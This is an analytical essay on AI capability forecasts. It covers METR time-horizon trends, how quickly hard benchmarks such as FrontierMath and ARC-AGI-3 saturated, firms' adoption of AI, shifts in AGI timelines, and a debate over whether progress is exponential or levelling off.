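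Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the 50% horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer increase their spending on it as quickly.

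METR's current tasks can't show whether this slowdown has begun. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of measurements, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including a fair number that the model usually fails. If METR had to rely on just five long tasks, a model that solved three instead of two would have a success rate of 60% instead of 40%. On a curve as steep as the one for the invented agent with a one-hour horizon, that one extra success would make the estimate about 2.6 times as long, raising it from 16 hours to 42, for example.

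A related forecast was clearly too slow. Researchers had measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning before they answer. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the low end of the full range, which runs from 8 minutes to an hour, is above the forecast for 2028.

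### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some of the hardest recent ones didn't last that long.

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one, and it solved the last one afterwards, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

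The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch AI started with 50 and its June 2026 correction left 43. This difference can't explain much of the rise. Adding the seven problems back and counting them all as failures would still give Astra a first result of 42 out of 50, or 84%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. It consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model at the time scored 0.5%. By late July the record was 30%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the first version, from 2019, models took about seven years to reach 98%.

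The Foundation also ran Astra in different test software, with features OpenAI had designed to help a model manage the information it is working with, and Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that both results date from the same day, so the extra 37 points don't measure progress over time. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one better shows what a developer can get Astra to do with suitable software.

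SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems on which AI Digest's forecasters had been too optimistic, stopped being a useful measure before any model achieved a perfect score. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

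If models can pass the faulty tests only by knowing the expected solutions, a model that doesn't know them can score at most about 84%, below the 88% that forecasters predicted. Faulty tests may therefore account for much of the shortfall that Epoch AI could not explain, though not all of it, because the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the original solution could pass even a faulty test.

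### Firms, customers and real work

Companies adopted AI much more slowly than models improved. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the number of firms using AI would grow by about a third in a year.

AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the Census figures for firms' use of AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Both sets of figures can be right because the Census question counts a firm once, whether it pays for one chatbot subscription or runs thousands of agents. Revenue also includes individual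 customers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI by people more than doubled.

Spending more on AI doesn't necessarily increase profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Similarly, a study of programming by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

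The 2016 survey and the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022 mostly asked what AI would be able to do, not how many firms would use it, so there are few forecasts of adoption to check. The gap is to be expected, given the distinction Sarma and colleagues draw between a capability, its widespread use and its effect on the economy.

Some firms may also be waiting because the models aren't good enough yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a small research organisation whose tasks may not be typical, but few employers know more about what AI can do.

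### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

People who made forecasts after November 2022 had used ChatGPT, and many had also seen the earlier forecasts fail. Even so, some of them didn't expect rapid progress.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts about AGI. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, so their two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

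Nobody can score those dates yet. On questions that can be checked sooner, the Institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Participants in its 2022 tournament made the same error, and the panel had those results to learn from.

An expert could accept this criticism and still defend a forecast of 2050. If AGI must be able to do the work of every occupation, its arrival depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. If AI becomes excellent at mathematics and programming but remains mediocre at running a hospital, for example, the benchmark forecasts will have been too low and AGI will still not have arrived. Mathematics scores can't show whether that is likely.

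Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the most recent large one was still AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. That survey predates reasoning models, so the 2047 date does not reflect what researchers came to believe after seeing them.

Metaculus forecasters, who can revise their answers daily, moved their expected dates for AGI later even though benchmark scores rose sharply. After GPT-4's release in 2023, they expected weak AGI in January 2026 and the stronger version in October 2031. By July 2026, those dates had moved to August 2028 and October 2032.

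Yet the forecasters hadn't necessarily become more pessimistic. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year. However long people have already waited, the median remaining wait stays the same, so the median date moves a year later for every year that passes. In the spring of 2023, weak AGI was about 2.8 years away by the Metaculus forecast. In July 2026 it was about 2.1 years away. If $w$ is the median wait in years, the yearly chance is

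$$1 - 2^{-1/w},$$

which gives about 22% in 2023 and 28% in 2026. On this simple model, forecasters thought weak AGI more likely to arrive in the next year than they had three years earlier, even though their date had moved back by more than two and a half years. For the stronger version, the wait fell from about 8.5 years to 6.2.

The actual forecasters did not simply assume a constant yearly chance. But anyone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date must expect to move the date later if it hasn't happened by then. Missing one such date, like January 2026, is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

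Another reason is that the question's rules require a single system to pass all the tests, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI could improve for years on everything that companies care about without anyone bothering to build such a system.

### The argument that progress is levelling off

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data don't prove exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

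$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)}}$$

Such a curve looks exponential at first, then flattens at a ceiling $\gamma$. Its growth starts to slow at the inflection point, which Kwa and colleagues had placed far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The sigmoid from Ge and colleagues was typically off by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it to minimise the error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, GPT-2's two-second horizon hardly matters and the fit depends mostly on a handful of the latest models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can easily pass close to those.

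The fitted sigmoid predicts a ceiling of about three to four hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best horizon at that point, in June 2025, was about an hour and a half to two hours. METR had already published a horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before the paper's date, but the paper didn't include that model. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. The new task set had lengthened some horizons by up to 55%, but dividing by 1.55 still leaves nearly eight hours.

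In their second model, Ge and colleagues treat a language model's ability as the product of two parts, what it can do without reasoning and how much reasoning adds, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that the product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, as one technology takes over when another flattens, but that growth ends after the last sigmoid bends unless someone invents a new technology. In their fit, ability without reasoning bent in November 2024, and the gains from reasoning would bend in June 2026.

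This version gives almost the same forecast as METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. METR's chart can't test it, because by then the best models had horizons that METR could no longer measure reliably. The ECI can test it indirectly. It has closely followed the logarithm of the horizon, so it should have levelled off after July too. Instead, the record ECI score rose to 169 in September and 174 in November. Progress could still slow soon, but these records are hard to reconcile with a plateau that had already begun.

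Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies to the paper with a list of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. Official projections of solar power, for example, repeatedly assumed that growth was about to slow, but it continued. The blog accepts that every exponential must end eventually, but objects to assuming that the end has come just when somebody analyses the data.

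For people who don't understand what drives a trend, it suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. The "scaling era" began around 2019, so after seven years the median guess is another seven. If a trend has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it ends within another $x$ years is

$$1 - \frac{T}{T+x},$$

and for $T = 7$ and $x = 2$ this is 22%.

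Lindy's law gives a reason to expect AI to keep improving, but much less reason to expect it to keep improving at the recent rate. The faster growth that began with reasoning models had lasted only about 1.7 years when the blog post appeared in May 2026. By the same formula, the chance of that pace ending within two years would be about 54%.

The other, more useful half of Ge and colleagues' argument is that continued fast growth may require another advance as large as reasoning. They described their paper as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal, and wrote that continued exponential growth was also plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

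### An audit of the evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support one without strong assumptions. His audit covers 62 AI systems and ends on 12 August 2026.

Testing a forecast that derives ability from computation, as Cotra's did, requires models for which both are known. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. People could estimate the computation for all 35 open-weight models, but METR's data included none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed models, but 19 of the 27 had no computation estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Companies stopped publishing the information as their models got stronger, so one can't treat the gaps as random.

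The public record also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's current horizon measurements supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) that Costa considered substantive. These measurements are useful, but they aren't independent confirmations of a trend, because a mistake in METR's method could affect all 52 at once, as its correction in March showed on a small scale.

A third difficulty is comparing scores across versions of a benchmark. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point gap between two models on the old test corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one. When he converted the scores to log-odds, the ratio was almost exactly one. Whether models seem to diverge faster on the new test therefore depends on the scale used. With only six models, he could reliably detect only distortions of about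 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

Costa chose the 62 systems himself, mainly for the analysis he had planned, so the 73% describes only his collection of systems. Ho and colleagues drew on 38 benchmarks, and their index agrees well with METR's horizons, which makes it less likely that the trend is an artefact of METR's tasks. But both measures rely largely on mathematics and code, so their agreement is not evidence about other kinds of work.

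### Benchmarks that models were about to master

The choice of benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is. Researchers rarely publish tests that current models already pass, and tests on which models score zero for years attract little attention. As a result, researchers and forecasters mostly track tasks that models are just becoming able to do.

Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and AI goes from useless to excellent at two of them but doesn't improve at the other eight. If people write benchmarks only for those two, every benchmark will saturate, although average ability across all ten has risen by only a fifth of that range. Developers strengthen the effect by training their models for the tests that customers and journalists look at. Ho and colleagues mention a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are,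 because few models do well on them.

This selection can't explain all of the surprises. The paper that introduced MATH predicted slow progress on it, and the ARC Prize Foundation looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Models still improved rapidly on both benchmarks.

The least biased evidence comes from tasks that people chose long before anyone knew which ones AI would learn first. The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey are the best such set, and AI learned some of them decades earlier than forecast and others later. The Census question about firms is also largely free of selection bias, because nobody chose it expecting the number to rise soon. That number has risen much more slowly than benchmark scores.
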